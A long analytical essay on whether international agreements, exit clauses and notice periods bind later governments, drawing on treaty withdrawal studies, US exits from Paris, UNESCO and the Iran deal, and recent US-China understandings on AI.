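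Weyrauch notes that the geopolitical explanation is incomplete because most outliers stay. The study covered exits by democracies between 1965 and 2014, and counted a state as an outlier if its voting record in the United Nations General Assembly was more than one standard deviation from the average of an organisation's other members. Weyrauch then examined whether the make-up of the government helped to explain which outliers left.

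Coalition governments were no more or less likely to leave than single-party ones, and the number of parties made no difference. Disagreement about international cooperation among the ministers responsible for foreign and economic affairs did matter. It made exit less likely when the state was an outlier, perhaps because one party could block exit, and more likely when the state was not. Weyrauch suggests that a small party with strong views can sometimes get its way when few people are paying attention.

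The paper is a draft, and the pattern did not appear when Weyrauch measured disagreement across all the parties in government. Still, the paper suggests that two governments in the same international position can make different decisions because of who holds which ministry.

### Whether one exit leads to others

Contagion was one of the main factors in the 2019 analysis, but in 2026 von Borzyskowski and Vabulas wrote that one exit does not usually prompt others. Weyrauch's draft supports the earlier result, since states were much more likely to leave an organisation in a year when it had many exits. But if the yearly count includes the state's own exit, some of the correlation is automatic.

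The two statements can both be true, because a large increase in a very small risk can still leave a small risk. Suppose a member normally has a 1 in 2,000 chance of leaving in a given year, and the departure of a major power raises this tenfold, to 1 in 200. An organisation with 50 remaining members would then have an average of only 0.25 further exits that year, so most such departures would not be followed by another that year.

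The 2026 brief also makes an exception for powerful states. After the United Kingdom left the United Nations Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other countries left over the next five years. They were not necessarily imitating the United Kingdom, since several members may have had the same complaint. Many of the historical peaks in withdrawals had a common cause, such as the start of the Cold War, when eastern European states left several organisations between 1949 and 1952. In other clusters, one country left several bodies, as Canada did to save money in the early 2010s.

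### How many come back

About half of the states that withdraw from an organisation later return. They return after the organisation or politics at home has changed, or when they find that they overestimated their leverage. The United Nations University reports that about 80% of suspended states return.

In the earlier repeated game, the cap never came back after an exit, and a 50% yearly chance of a hostile government in Arden was enough to ruin the agreement. The result changes if Arden has a 10% chance of returning in each year after an exit, which makes it more likely than not to be back within seven years. The agreement is then worth about 5.9 to Belmar, more than the 4 it could get by cheating, so Belmar does better to comply. This assumes that Belmar will take Arden back after an open withdrawal but never after cheating, and it ignores the expense of rebuilding missiles and scrapping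 them again.

A state can probably rejoin an organisation more easily than an arms treaty. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, twice and rejoined it twice, and is due to leave again at the end of 2026. It could rejoin because the agency kept running without it. If Arden leaves a missile cap agreed only with Belmar, the treaty ends, and a later government that wanted it back would have to persuade Belmar to negotiate again.

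These returns also suggest that governments matter more than the results on nationalism imply. If half of all withdrawals end partly because domestic politics has changed, a change of government can at least reverse a withdrawal, and it probably sometimes causes one too.

### Why the results differ

The studies measure different events, so some of the disagreement is only apparent.

| Study | Agreements | Political change or trait | Outcome | Result |
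|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grieco and colleagues | IMF Article VIII | Executive shifts from right to left | Compliance with the rule | Constraint weakens but remains |
| Leeds and colleagues | Bilateral alliances, 1919–2001 | Leader has different supporters | Ending the alliance early | More likely in non-democracies, no effect in democracies |
| Blum and Potrafke | NATO's 2% target | Large left–right change | Growth in military spending | Slower among countries below the target |
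| McWarda and Park | Investment treaties, 1980–2020 | Party that signed | Strictness and lasting satisfaction | The left's treaties are milder and satisfy for longer |
| Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | International organisations | Nationalism in government and opposition | Withdrawal | No consistent link |

The studies that found an effect in democracies looked at conduct that a government can change gradually. A finance minister, for example, can trim a defence budget without a vote on NATO membership. Ending an alliance or leaving an organisation is a single public act that parliament, allies and officials can resist. New governments in democracies may often do less than their predecessors promised but seldom withdraw from the agreements, in which case Leeds and colleagues and Blum and Potrafke are both right.

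A more serious difficulty is that researchers treat a change of government and a state's geopolitical divergence from other members as separate causes of withdrawal, although the first may cause the second. A new government can change how its country votes at the United Nations within months, and so turn it into an outlier. Turnover would then lead to withdrawal through divergence.

Suppose 10% of states are outliers in normal times and 40% are after a hostile party takes power, and that each year 1 in 500 outliers leaves an organisation, compared with 1 in 2,000 other states. The average yearly risk is then 0.065% in normal times and 0.11% after the change of government, an increase of about 70%. A model that controls for divergence in effect compares outliers only with outliers. Their rates before and after the change are identical, so turnover appears to have no effect.

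A state can diverge from an agreement's other members without a change of government. The other members' positions may shift while its own stays the same, or a new rival may alarm all of its political parties equally. In those cases, the divergence that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe is a separate cause of withdrawal. Their results show that outliers are more likely to leave, but not how often a change of government made the state an outlier.

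All these studies also fail to capture governments' caution when they sign. If Belmar expects trouble from Arden's opposition, it may ask for a smaller cap or refuse to sign. The agreements that governments do sign will therefore survive turnover better than the ones they avoided would have. This means the rate of exit after elections can be low even when the commitment problem is severe.

### What data would settle it

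To get better evidence, researchers would first establish what a new government thought of a particular agreement before taking office. They could use manifestos, campaign speeches and the party's votes on ratification. They would then record everything the government did about the agreement, including carrying it out slowly, demanding new terms, openly breaching it, giving notice of withdrawal and rejoining. The record would need to cover treaties between two countries and political commitments as well as international organisations.

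Close elections would help show whether changes of government cause breach or withdrawal. A country where a party hostile to an agreement narrowly wins with 50.5% of the vote is probably very similar to one where such a party narrowly loses with 49.5%. If the two countries then differ in whether they keep to their agreements, the new government is the likely reason. Another check is to study successions that change the leader but not the policy, as when a president dies and an ally takes over. These should have little effect if governments abandon agreements because of their policy preferences.

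Withdrawal is so rare that it is hard to test whether changes of government lead to it. Suppose 0.2% of agreements end by withdrawal during a friendly government's four-year term, in line with the rate for organisations, and 0.6% do during a hostile one's. A researcher would need about 3,900 cases under each kind of government to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the study covered only agreements that political parties had openly fought over, the rates might be 2% and 10%, and about 135 cases of each kind would be enough.

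Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas told the academic blog Duck of Minerva that future exits may differ from the historical pattern, given how many agreements and institutions the Trump administration has been leaving. Their statistical test of nationalism ends in 2014, before Trump first took office.

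## Whether legal form and exit terms hold a later government

Belmar cannot choose who governs Arden, but it can bargain over the form and exit terms of their missile cap agreement. It could insist on a binding treaty rather than a political promise, ask that Arden's legislature approve the deal, or demand long notice before any exit. Later governments have left agreements with each of these protections. The protections mainly affected how long an exit took, what the other parties could do about it, and how easily the departing country could rejoin.

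### When the law lets a state leave

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention lets a state leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) notes that any state skipping the required steps remains a party and may be in breach once it stops performing. Even a proper exit ends only future duties, so the state must still answer for any earlier breach.

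Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state that relies on either exception must give twelve months' notice. This wording was a compromise. Fitzmaurice had proposed in 1957 that such treaties should normally end only by common agreement, with exceptions for types such as alliances and trade treaties. Humphrey Waldock, the next rapporteur, drew up lists of treaty types in 1963 and put disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely. If Arden and Belmar left out an exit clause, Arden's new president would have a weak legal case for leaving.

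A ban on exit is hard to enforce. The Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization (WHO) around 1950, and Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although neither body's founding treaty had an exit clause. They came back within a few years, paid part of their missed dues and agreed to be treated as if they had only been inactive. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, writing for Good Authority, know of no organisation that has refused to let a member leave.

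Arden's president might invoke Article 62, which covers a *fundamental change of circumstances*. It applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform. An ordinary change of government does not meet these conditions. Arden already held elections when it signed, so both sides could foresee a new president. Arden's duty to hold no more than 100 missiles has also not changed.

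The International Court of Justice rejected this argument even after a much larger political change. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia, both then communist, signed a treaty to build dams on the Danube. Hungary renounced it in 1992, arguing, among other things, that the fall of communism had fundamentally changed the circumstances. The court held in 1997 that the political conditions of 1977 were not tied closely enough to the treaty's purpose for their disappearance to radically alter the parties' obligations.

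### Who can take the United States out

Domestic law determines who may order an exit. Some courts have required governments to get parliament's approval first. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) cites the UK Supreme Court's 2017 ruling on leaving the European Union and a South African ruling of the same year on leaving the International Criminal Court.

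The US Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter gave notice that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan, and Senator Barry Goldwater sued him. The Supreme Court dismissed the case a year later without deciding who had the power to end a treaty. Presidents have since left treaties on their own authority. Helfer wrote in 2005 that, in the conventional view, US law allows this if the exit is valid under international law.

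Congress has tried to limit the president's power to withdraw from treaties. A 2023 law forbids the president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no court has tested it. In 2019 Congress required the administration to inform it at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, under which members fly unarmed observation flights over each other's territory. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and its lawyers called the requirement unconstitutional.

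A US president can end an executive agreement that rests on presidential power alone. Lawyers disagree more about agreements that rest on an act of Congress, such as many trade deals. Even if the president can end the international obligation, that act stays in force until Congress repeals it. The president can stop carrying out a political commitment unless a statute requires the same conduct.

The three forms therefore differ much more in how hard they are to enter than in how hard they are to leave. Joining a treaty requires the votes of 67 senators, but under current practice the president can withdraw alone.

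### The Iran deal and the ABM Treaty

The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 took the weakest legal form. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United States and other powers lifted sanctions. The Obama administration told Congress that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, but a set of political commitments. It had little choice, because a treaty would have needed the votes of 21 Republican senators even if every Democrat and independent supported it. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had written to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke a deal Congress had not approved "with the stroke of a pen".

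Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. He objected that important limits on Iran's nuclear programme would expire and that the deal ignored the country's missiles and its support for armed groups. American sanctions relief depended on waivers that the president had to renew every few months, so he could end it by not renewing them. The deal required no notice, but the US Treasury gave companies 90 or 180 days to wind up their business with Iran, and the last sanctions returned on 5 November. If the deal had been a treaty with a six-month notice period, the withdrawal would have taken effect on 8 November, three days later.

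Britain, France and Germany stayed in the nuclear deal, and the European Union forbade European companies to obey the American sanctions, though many large firms left Iran anyway. Iran kept to the deal's limits for about a year, then began to exceed them. It also sued the United States under a 1955 friendship treaty, since the nuclear deal gave it no right to sue. In October 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to ease sanctions affecting food, medicine and aircraft safety. The same day, the United States announced that it would leave the 1955 treaty, which the Senate had approved. The binding 1955 treaty let Iran go to court but did not keep the United States in either agreement.

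By leaving, the United States also lost the right the deal gave each participant to restore United Nations sanctions if Iran broke its promises. When Washington tried to do this in 2020, most members of the Security Council replied that it was no longer a participant. Britain, France and Germany used the same procedure successfully in 2025.

The ABM Treaty had the strongest legal form available, and the Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2 in 1972. A party could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests", but it had to say what those events were. Helfer points out that most exit clauses require no reason. Arms control treaties often require one, though the departing state judges for itself whether its reason is good enough.

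George W. Bush, who had campaigned for missile defences, gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. He said that terrorists and hostile states might acquire long-range missiles and that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued over the withdrawal, and a judge dismissed their case. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. In May 2002 he and Bush signed a new treaty to reduce deployed warheads. The day after the ABM Treaty ended in June, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an arms treaty that had never taken effect.

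Trump left the Iran deal, a political commitment, nearly 16 months after taking office. The ABM Treaty, which the Senate had approved, ended nearly 17 months into Bush's presidency. The treaty therefore lasted about a month longer than the deal after a president who wanted to leave took office.

### Paris and Kyoto

The Obama administration joined the Paris Agreement in 2016 as an executive agreement. To avoid needing a Senate vote, its negotiators had insisted that countries' emissions targets not be legally binding. In the last hours of the talks, American lawyers noticed that one clause said rich countries "shall" cut emissions, and they got it changed to "should".

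Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, complaining that it put the American economy at an unfair disadvantage. But no party could give notice in the agreement's first three years, and notice then took a year to take effect. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim 2024) points out that the exit therefore took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Joe Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States was out for only 107 days.

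The delay depended partly on how Trump chose to leave. Under Article 28 of the Paris Agreement, a country that leaves the agreement's parent treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, also leaves the agreement. The convention required only a year's notice, so the United States could have been out of both by the middle of 2018.

The three-year bar on giving notice did not protect against the second US exit. Folha de Pernambuco's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026) dates that exit to 27 January 2026, a year and a week after Trump returned to office. Even if the bar had restarted when the United States rejoined under Biden in February 2021, it would have ended in February 2024. A country that rejoins at the start of one four-year term can always give notice by the start of the next.

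André Corrêa do Lago, the Brazilian diplomat who presided over the 2025 climate conference, said in November 2026 that no other country had followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. KSL's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) reports that the United Nations Environment Programme now expects about 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries keep their promises. That is about 0.1°C more than it expected a year earlier, which the agency attributes to the American exit and revised figures for past emissions. Its forecast under current policies remained about 2.8°C. The exit removed an American promise from the forecast based on promises, but American policies had already moved away from that promise.

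Partners may have less confidence in the United States the next time it returns. Reuters's *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (2026) quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, telling delegates that her party had called Trump's first term "an aberration" that would not happen again. California's governor and other Democrats promised at the same conference that the United States would rejoin.

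Canada took far longer to leave the Kyoto Protocol, although its Conservative government disliked the agreement from the start. A Liberal government ratified the protocol in 2002 and promised to hold average emissions in 2008–2012 to 6% below their 1990 level. The Conservatives took office in February 2006 and said the target was out of reach. They had no majority in parliament, and in 2007 the opposition parties passed a law ordering them to plan for compliance. The government published a plan that did not meet the target, and a court declined to intervene.

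Canada gave notice of its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol on 15 December 2011, seven months after the Conservatives won a majority. The environment minister said that complying would mean buying about C$14 billion of emissions credits, and that the protocol did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China. Parliament repealed the 2007 law on implementing the protocol, and the Federal Court ruled that the government could leave without parliament's approval. China called the decision regrettable, but no country punished Canada for it.

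Canada's exit took effect 16 days before the target period ended. Countries that missed their targets were supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, so Canada escaped the penalty by leaving first. For almost seven years before that, the treaty had bound a government that had no intention of carrying it out. Belmar would gain little from keeping Arden in the missile cap if Arden's government likewise did not intend to comply.

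### UNESCO and the 66 bodies

The United States has left UNESCO more than once, although the legal form of the agreement stayed the same. UNESCO's constitution originally had no exit clause. After three communist countries left in the 1950s, the United States proposed an amendment to allow withdrawal, and it later used the resulting clause for its own exits. Notice takes effect at the end of the following calendar year.

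Ronald Reagan's administration gave notice in December 1983 that the United States would leave UNESCO, complaining of political bias and waste, and left at the end of 1984. The country stayed out through Bill Clinton's eight years in office and returned in 2003 under George W. Bush, a Republican like Reagan. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute the return to reforms at UNESCO and Bush's search for support over Iraq. Trump's first administration left at the end of 2018, citing bias against Israel among its reasons. Biden rejoined in 2023, partly to stop China from gaining influence in America's absence. To rejoin, he needed Congress to waive a funding ban, and he agreed to pay about $619 million in arrears. Trump gave notice again in July 2025, and the third US exit is due on 31 December 2026.

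On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered a much broader withdrawal in a memorandum, published in the US government's official gazette as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). It covers 66 bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations, according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026). The administration said many of the bodies promoted "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs" that conflicted with American sovereignty.

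The requirements for leaving these bodies vary greatly. For United Nations bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding, which often needs no notice. Only six of the 66 are formal intergovernmental organisations, according to Good Authority. Leaving even six would break with past practice, since the United States had previously left only 18 such organisations and never more than two in a year.

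The climate convention is a treaty, so leaving it requires formal notice. The United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026) records that the United States gave notice on 27 February 2026 and that its withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* notes that the United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the convention and is the first country to announce its withdrawal.

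The United States went on to leave the Venice Commission, which advises on constitutional law, in January. In September it gave notice that it would leave the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which only Russia and Belarus had left before. The Council replied that it remained open to working with the United States again, and Associated Press' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026) reported that Washington was considering more withdrawals. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills, and under international law the executive would have to take back a notice.

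Trump's withdrawal from the climate convention may outlast his term, unlike his earlier withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. Only members of the convention can join Paris, so a later president would have to rejoin the convention first, which takes 90 days. Lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's approval in 1992 would still count. If it does not, a president would need the votes of 67 senators before returning to either agreement.

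### Easy exits and hard ones

Negotiators cannot avoid this problem simply by making exit difficult. An easy exit persuades more states to join and, according to Helfer, may let them accept deeper commitments. It also gives a later government a lawful alternative to staying in and breaking the rules year after year, as Canada did. But it tempts governments to leave once the terms become a burden.

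A strict exit clause can also screen out half-hearted governments, because they will refuse to sign. This helps Belmar only if the government that signs the agreement is also the one that has to carry it out. Arden's first president was sincere and would have accepted a strict clause.

*(Re)discovering the continent* finds that the typical agreement in a random sample of treaties has both a withdrawal clause and an end date. A withdrawal clause can include a *waiting period*, which bars any exit in the agreement's first years, and a *notice period*, which delays an exit after a government announces it. The Paris Agreement has both.

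In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) argued that treaties meant to overcome a commitment problem should have longer waiting periods, because an early exit reduces what the remaining parties gain. Koremenos later found this pattern, along with longer notice periods in treaties where the main danger was cheating. Notice removes the advantage of surprise because the other parties can prepare before the exit takes effect.

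In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) uses Koremenos and Nau's data on 86 agreements to choose a notice period for an AI treaty, and reports that four months falls at the 28th percentile. Most notice periods are longer, but few governments leave office within a few months of giving notice.

Investment treaties contain much stricter terms. Huikuri and Shim coded the exit clauses of 2,536 of them and calculated how long each would remain in force if a party tried to leave the day after ratifying it. Some allow exit at any time, while others bind the parties for ten years or more. The strictest allow notice only during a set window and renew automatically if nobody uses it. If such a window opens briefly once every ten years, a hostile government that serves four years has about a 40% chance of being in office when it opens, and one that serves eight years has about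 an 80% chance.

Many investment treaties also protect existing investments for ten or twenty years after a country withdraws. This protection has some force because an investor can take the government to arbitration and try to seize its assets abroad, but arbitration could not be used to seize Arden's missiles.

Huikuri and Shim found that democracies that export capital tend to sign treaties that bind both sides for longer when the partner is an autocracy than when it is another democracy. They accept an easier exit with other democracies because their own voters may later want different rules. The pattern did not hold for autocratic exporters. Governments that expect turnover at home therefore have a reason to keep exit easy, even though the prospect of turnover worries their partners.

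A correlation between easy exit clauses and exits does not show that the clauses cause the exits. A government that expects trouble at home may ask for an easy clause, and the same trouble may later bring in a successor that leaves. Huikuri and Shim stress that exit clauses affect when a government leaves once it has decided to, and the American cases show the same effect.

### When a notice period outlasts a government

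A notice period can save an agreement if the government that gave notice loses power before the period ends. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke its notice until the exit takes effect, so a successor that supports the agreement can cancel the exit without rejoining.

| Exit | Notice given | Exit due | Government that gave notice left office | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
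| Gambia, International Criminal Court | November 2016 | November 2017 | January 2017 | Successor revoked the notice |
| United States, WHO | July 2020 | July 2021 | January 2021 | Successor revoked the notice |
| United States, International Labour Organization | November 1975 | November 1977 | January 1977 | Successor let the exit go ahead |
| United States, Paris (first exit) | November 2019 | November 2020 | January 2021 | Left, then rejoined in February 2021 |
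| United States, Open Skies | May 2020 | November 2020 | January 2021 | Left, and the successor stayed out |
| Canada, Kyoto | December 2011 | December 2012 | November 2015 | Left, and the successor stayed out |
| United States, ABM Treaty | December 2001 | June 2002 | January 2009 | Left, and the treaty ended |

In the Gambia and WHO cases, the government gave a year's notice with less than a year left in office, so its successor could cancel the notice before it took effect. The same nearly happened with the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, which took effect 77 days before Biden's inauguration. If the agreement had delayed it until then, he could have cancelled the notice and the United States would never have left.

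A long notice period may not prevent a withdrawal, even when it leaves the final decision to a new government. Gerald Ford's administration gave two years' notice that the United States would leave the International Labour Organization, complaining that the organisation had become too political. Jimmy Carter took office with ten months of the notice still to run and could have revoked it, but he let the withdrawal take effect and did not rejoin until 1980.

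A hostile government can also get around a one-year notice period by giving notice early in its term. Trump notified the WHO in the fourth year of his first term, too late for the exit to take effect before he left office. On the first day of his second term, he ordered exits from both the WHO and Paris. Ahmad (2025), in *US to Officially Withdraw from WHO in 2026 After Trump’s Decision*, reported that the WHO had received the formal letter within the week. Both exits took effect in January 2026, with three years of the term left.

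A notice period must be longer than a hostile government's time in office to outlast one that gives notice at once. For a president with a four-year term, this means more than four years, or more than eight if the president wins re-election. Few governments would sign an arms treaty on such terms, because they might need to leave quickly if a partner started cheating or a new enemy appeared.

A shorter notice period can still give others time to act. South Africa announced in October 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court. Its High Court ruled the following February that the government should have asked parliament, and the government revoked the notice in March. In 2018 the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail. It thought it paid too much to deliver foreign parcels, especially from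 China. The other members agreed to better terms before the year was up, and the United States stayed.

Notice would also give Belmar time to rearm. Suppose that Arden needs one year to rebuild its missiles and Belmar needs two, and that for each the first half of that time goes to preparing factories, which the cap allows. With six months' notice, Arden has its missiles six months after the exit and Belmar 18 months after it, so Belmar is at a disadvantage for a year. With a year's notice, Belmar finishes preparing its factories before the exit, and the gap falls to six months. Longer notice would not narrow the gap further.

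### What legal form adds

Agreements in a weaker form may fail more often simply because governments use weak forms when they lack support at home. Suppose 100 agreements have broad support and 100 have narrow support, and later governments abandon 5% of the first group and 40% of the second, whatever form the agreements take. If 80 of the broadly supported agreements and 10 of the others are treaties, and the rest are political commitments, later governments will abandon about 9% of the treaties and 34% of the political commitments, a gap due entirely to the difference in support.

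The Iran deal fits this explanation. To win the votes of 21 Republican senators, it would probably have needed stricter terms, and a Republican president would have had less reason to leave it. Those senators' support and the stricter terms would have provided most of the extra protection. Treaty status alone would have added a notice period and perhaps a right to sue.

The ABM Treaty is better evidence, because its legal form stayed the same while its political support changed. It lasted nearly thirty years, and for most of that time leaders in both parties saw some value in it. In 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 for a bill to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. Many Democrats who voted for it still hoped to amend the treaty rather than leave it, but by then few senators defended the treaty's central purpose. President George W. Bush announced in 2001 that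 the United States would withdraw, and the approval of 88 senators in 1972 did little to prevent it.

These cases show that a determined executive can leave a binding treaty almost as quickly as a political commitment, especially if the treaty has a short notice period and nobody at home can block the exit. But they are all famous exits, mostly American, so they cannot show that legal form never matters. Some governments may have stayed in a treaty because leaving looked too difficult or shameful. Grieco and colleagues' work on the International Monetary Fund suggests that a binding rule can have some effect on a government that dislikes it.

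Legal form matters more when a later government wants to return. Biden needed only a signature to rejoin the Paris Agreement, which applied to the United States again 30 days later. If rejoining a treaty requires fresh approval from 67 senators, a single hostile president may end US membership permanently. Suppose friendly and hostile presidents alternate every four years, each hostile one leaves after a year, and each friendly one rejoins after a month. The country would belong to an agreement like Paris about 61% of the time. Its membership in a treaty it could not rejoin would last only through the first friendly term and one year of the next.

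Whether a partner would want such an on-and-off agreement depends on what it has to give up. Other countries can keep cutting emissions while the United States is out of the agreement, and most of what they build, such as wind farms, is still useful to them. Belmar would have to rebuild its missiles each time Arden left and scrap them each time Arden returned. Belmar would have good reason to prefer a treaty that is hard to leave, but if Arden's president can withdraw with one signature, requiring Senate-style approval would only make it harder for Arden to rejoin.

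## International understandings on AI across changes of government

A future American president could drop everything the United States and China have agreed about AI without giving notice, whereas Canada had to give a year's notice to leave the Kyoto Protocol. By early December 2026 the two governments had published no joint text on AI, so there was no exit clause to follow. Most of the wider international commitments on AI are summit declarations, and the one AI treaty the United States has signed remains unratified.

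### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The American record of the results is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its lines on AI, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a notice from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports the same two results just as briefly.

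Neither account defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, while Xinhua kept "artificial intelligence". Both governments seem to mean AI in general, but most specialists use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A later government that wanted to report less could therefore argue that the channel covers only such systems.

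Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides had yet to work out the details of the channel when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported that day.

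The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not match. According to the official Chinese summary, published as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The summary did not mention the incident channel or military AI, and the "action plan" that the two sides agreed to draw up was for the relationship as a whole. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he gave no content, timetable or method.

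Bessent reported a more specific result, that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement issued after the talks included it. His wording also varied. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes" and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

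The first promise would restrict the ship defences that many navies already own, which can fire at incoming missiles automatically. The second covers only the order to begin a large operation, which neither government is known to want to hand to a machine. A successor in either country could adopt Bessent's narrower version, change nothing and say that it was keeping the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions people should make. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

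An unwritten promise can bind a state. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 an international court ruled that this promise bound Norway. But Ihlen was answering a specific Danish request, and he made a written note of his answer. The public knows of the military understanding only through Bessent's paraphrase, and nothing suggests that Trump or Xi meant to create a legal duty. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so neither could easily sue the other.

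In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. It is the most formal document planned, though it concerns the two armed forces more than AI. Whether it would be binding depends on what the two sides intend. The next American president may inherit some scheduled meetings, a way to reach Chinese officials and perhaps a signed memorandum, and could end the meetings by not attending and the contact with officials by not answering.

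### The American transition of January 2025

Joe Biden's administration made several international commitments on AI before Donald Trump replaced him. What happened to those commitments is a small test of how a change of government affects international agreements.

Biden and Xi reached the best known of these understandings in Lima in November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the election. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House statement, in which the two leaders affirmed the need for "human control" over any use of nuclear weapons. The Chinese summary made the same point. Trump's administration has not renounced the understanding, and there is no public sign that either country has acted against it. But the administration did not take an obvious chance to repeat it. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward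 Peace* (2026), the text that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen, reaffirms that a nuclear war must never be fought but does not mention AI.

The Lima promise required no change in United States policy, because the country's 2022 nuclear policy review already required a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. It probably required no change from China either, since no Chinese plan to automate a launch is known. If the enforcement account is right, almost any successor should keep a promise that requires so little change.

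American and Chinese diplomats held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Times (2026) reports that Reuters described talks planned for the summer of 2026 as the first official AI dialogue under Trump. That leaves a gap of about two years, although another meeting would have taken only some officials' time. The change of government may not be the only reason for the gap, because the Biden administration held no second round in its remaining eight months.

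The multilateral record begins with a declaration that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The signatories warned that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to cooperate, but they set no rules. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the United States and 26 other countries went a little further, promising to work on thresholds for severe risk and discuss them before the following summit in France.

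By the Paris summit of February 2025, Trump was president. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there, and the United States refused to sign the final declaration. Biden had never agreed to that text, so the refusal broke no promise, but it ended American support for the summits' earlier emphasis on safety. Britain also refused to sign, partly because it thought the text said too little about national security. The declaration did not include the thresholds promised in Seoul. France had planned a broader agenda before Trump's election, so the thresholds might well have been left out even if Biden's chosen successor had won.

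Trump revoked the executive order behind much of Biden's AI policy on his first day in office, but his administration kept the AI Safety Institute. Biden's government had announced the institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, with a first budget of around $10 million. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security and competitiveness. The institute cost little to keep, and a government that wanted to beat China in AI still had a use for people who could test models.

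The closest thing to a binding commitment is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the United States signed in September 2024. The convention requires parties to assess the risks of AI systems and to offer remedies to people whose rights those systems violate. It lets each party decide whether to apply these duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other means, and it exempts national security. A party can leave on a little over three months' notice.

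The United States has not needed that exit clause because it never ratified the convention. Biden left office without doing so, and Trump's administration has neither ratified it nor withdrawn the signature. The United States therefore has only the interim duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. In 2002, George W. Bush ended that duty for the treaty creating the International Criminal Court with a short letter to the United Nations. Ratifying the AI convention might have required fairly little of the United States, because rules that Trump's budget office issued in April 2025 still make federal agencies test and assess AI systems with a high impact on people's rights or safety. The objection was probably more to accepting international rules than to the burden of these particular ones. The American exits from other Council of Europe bodies in 2026 make ratification look even less likely.

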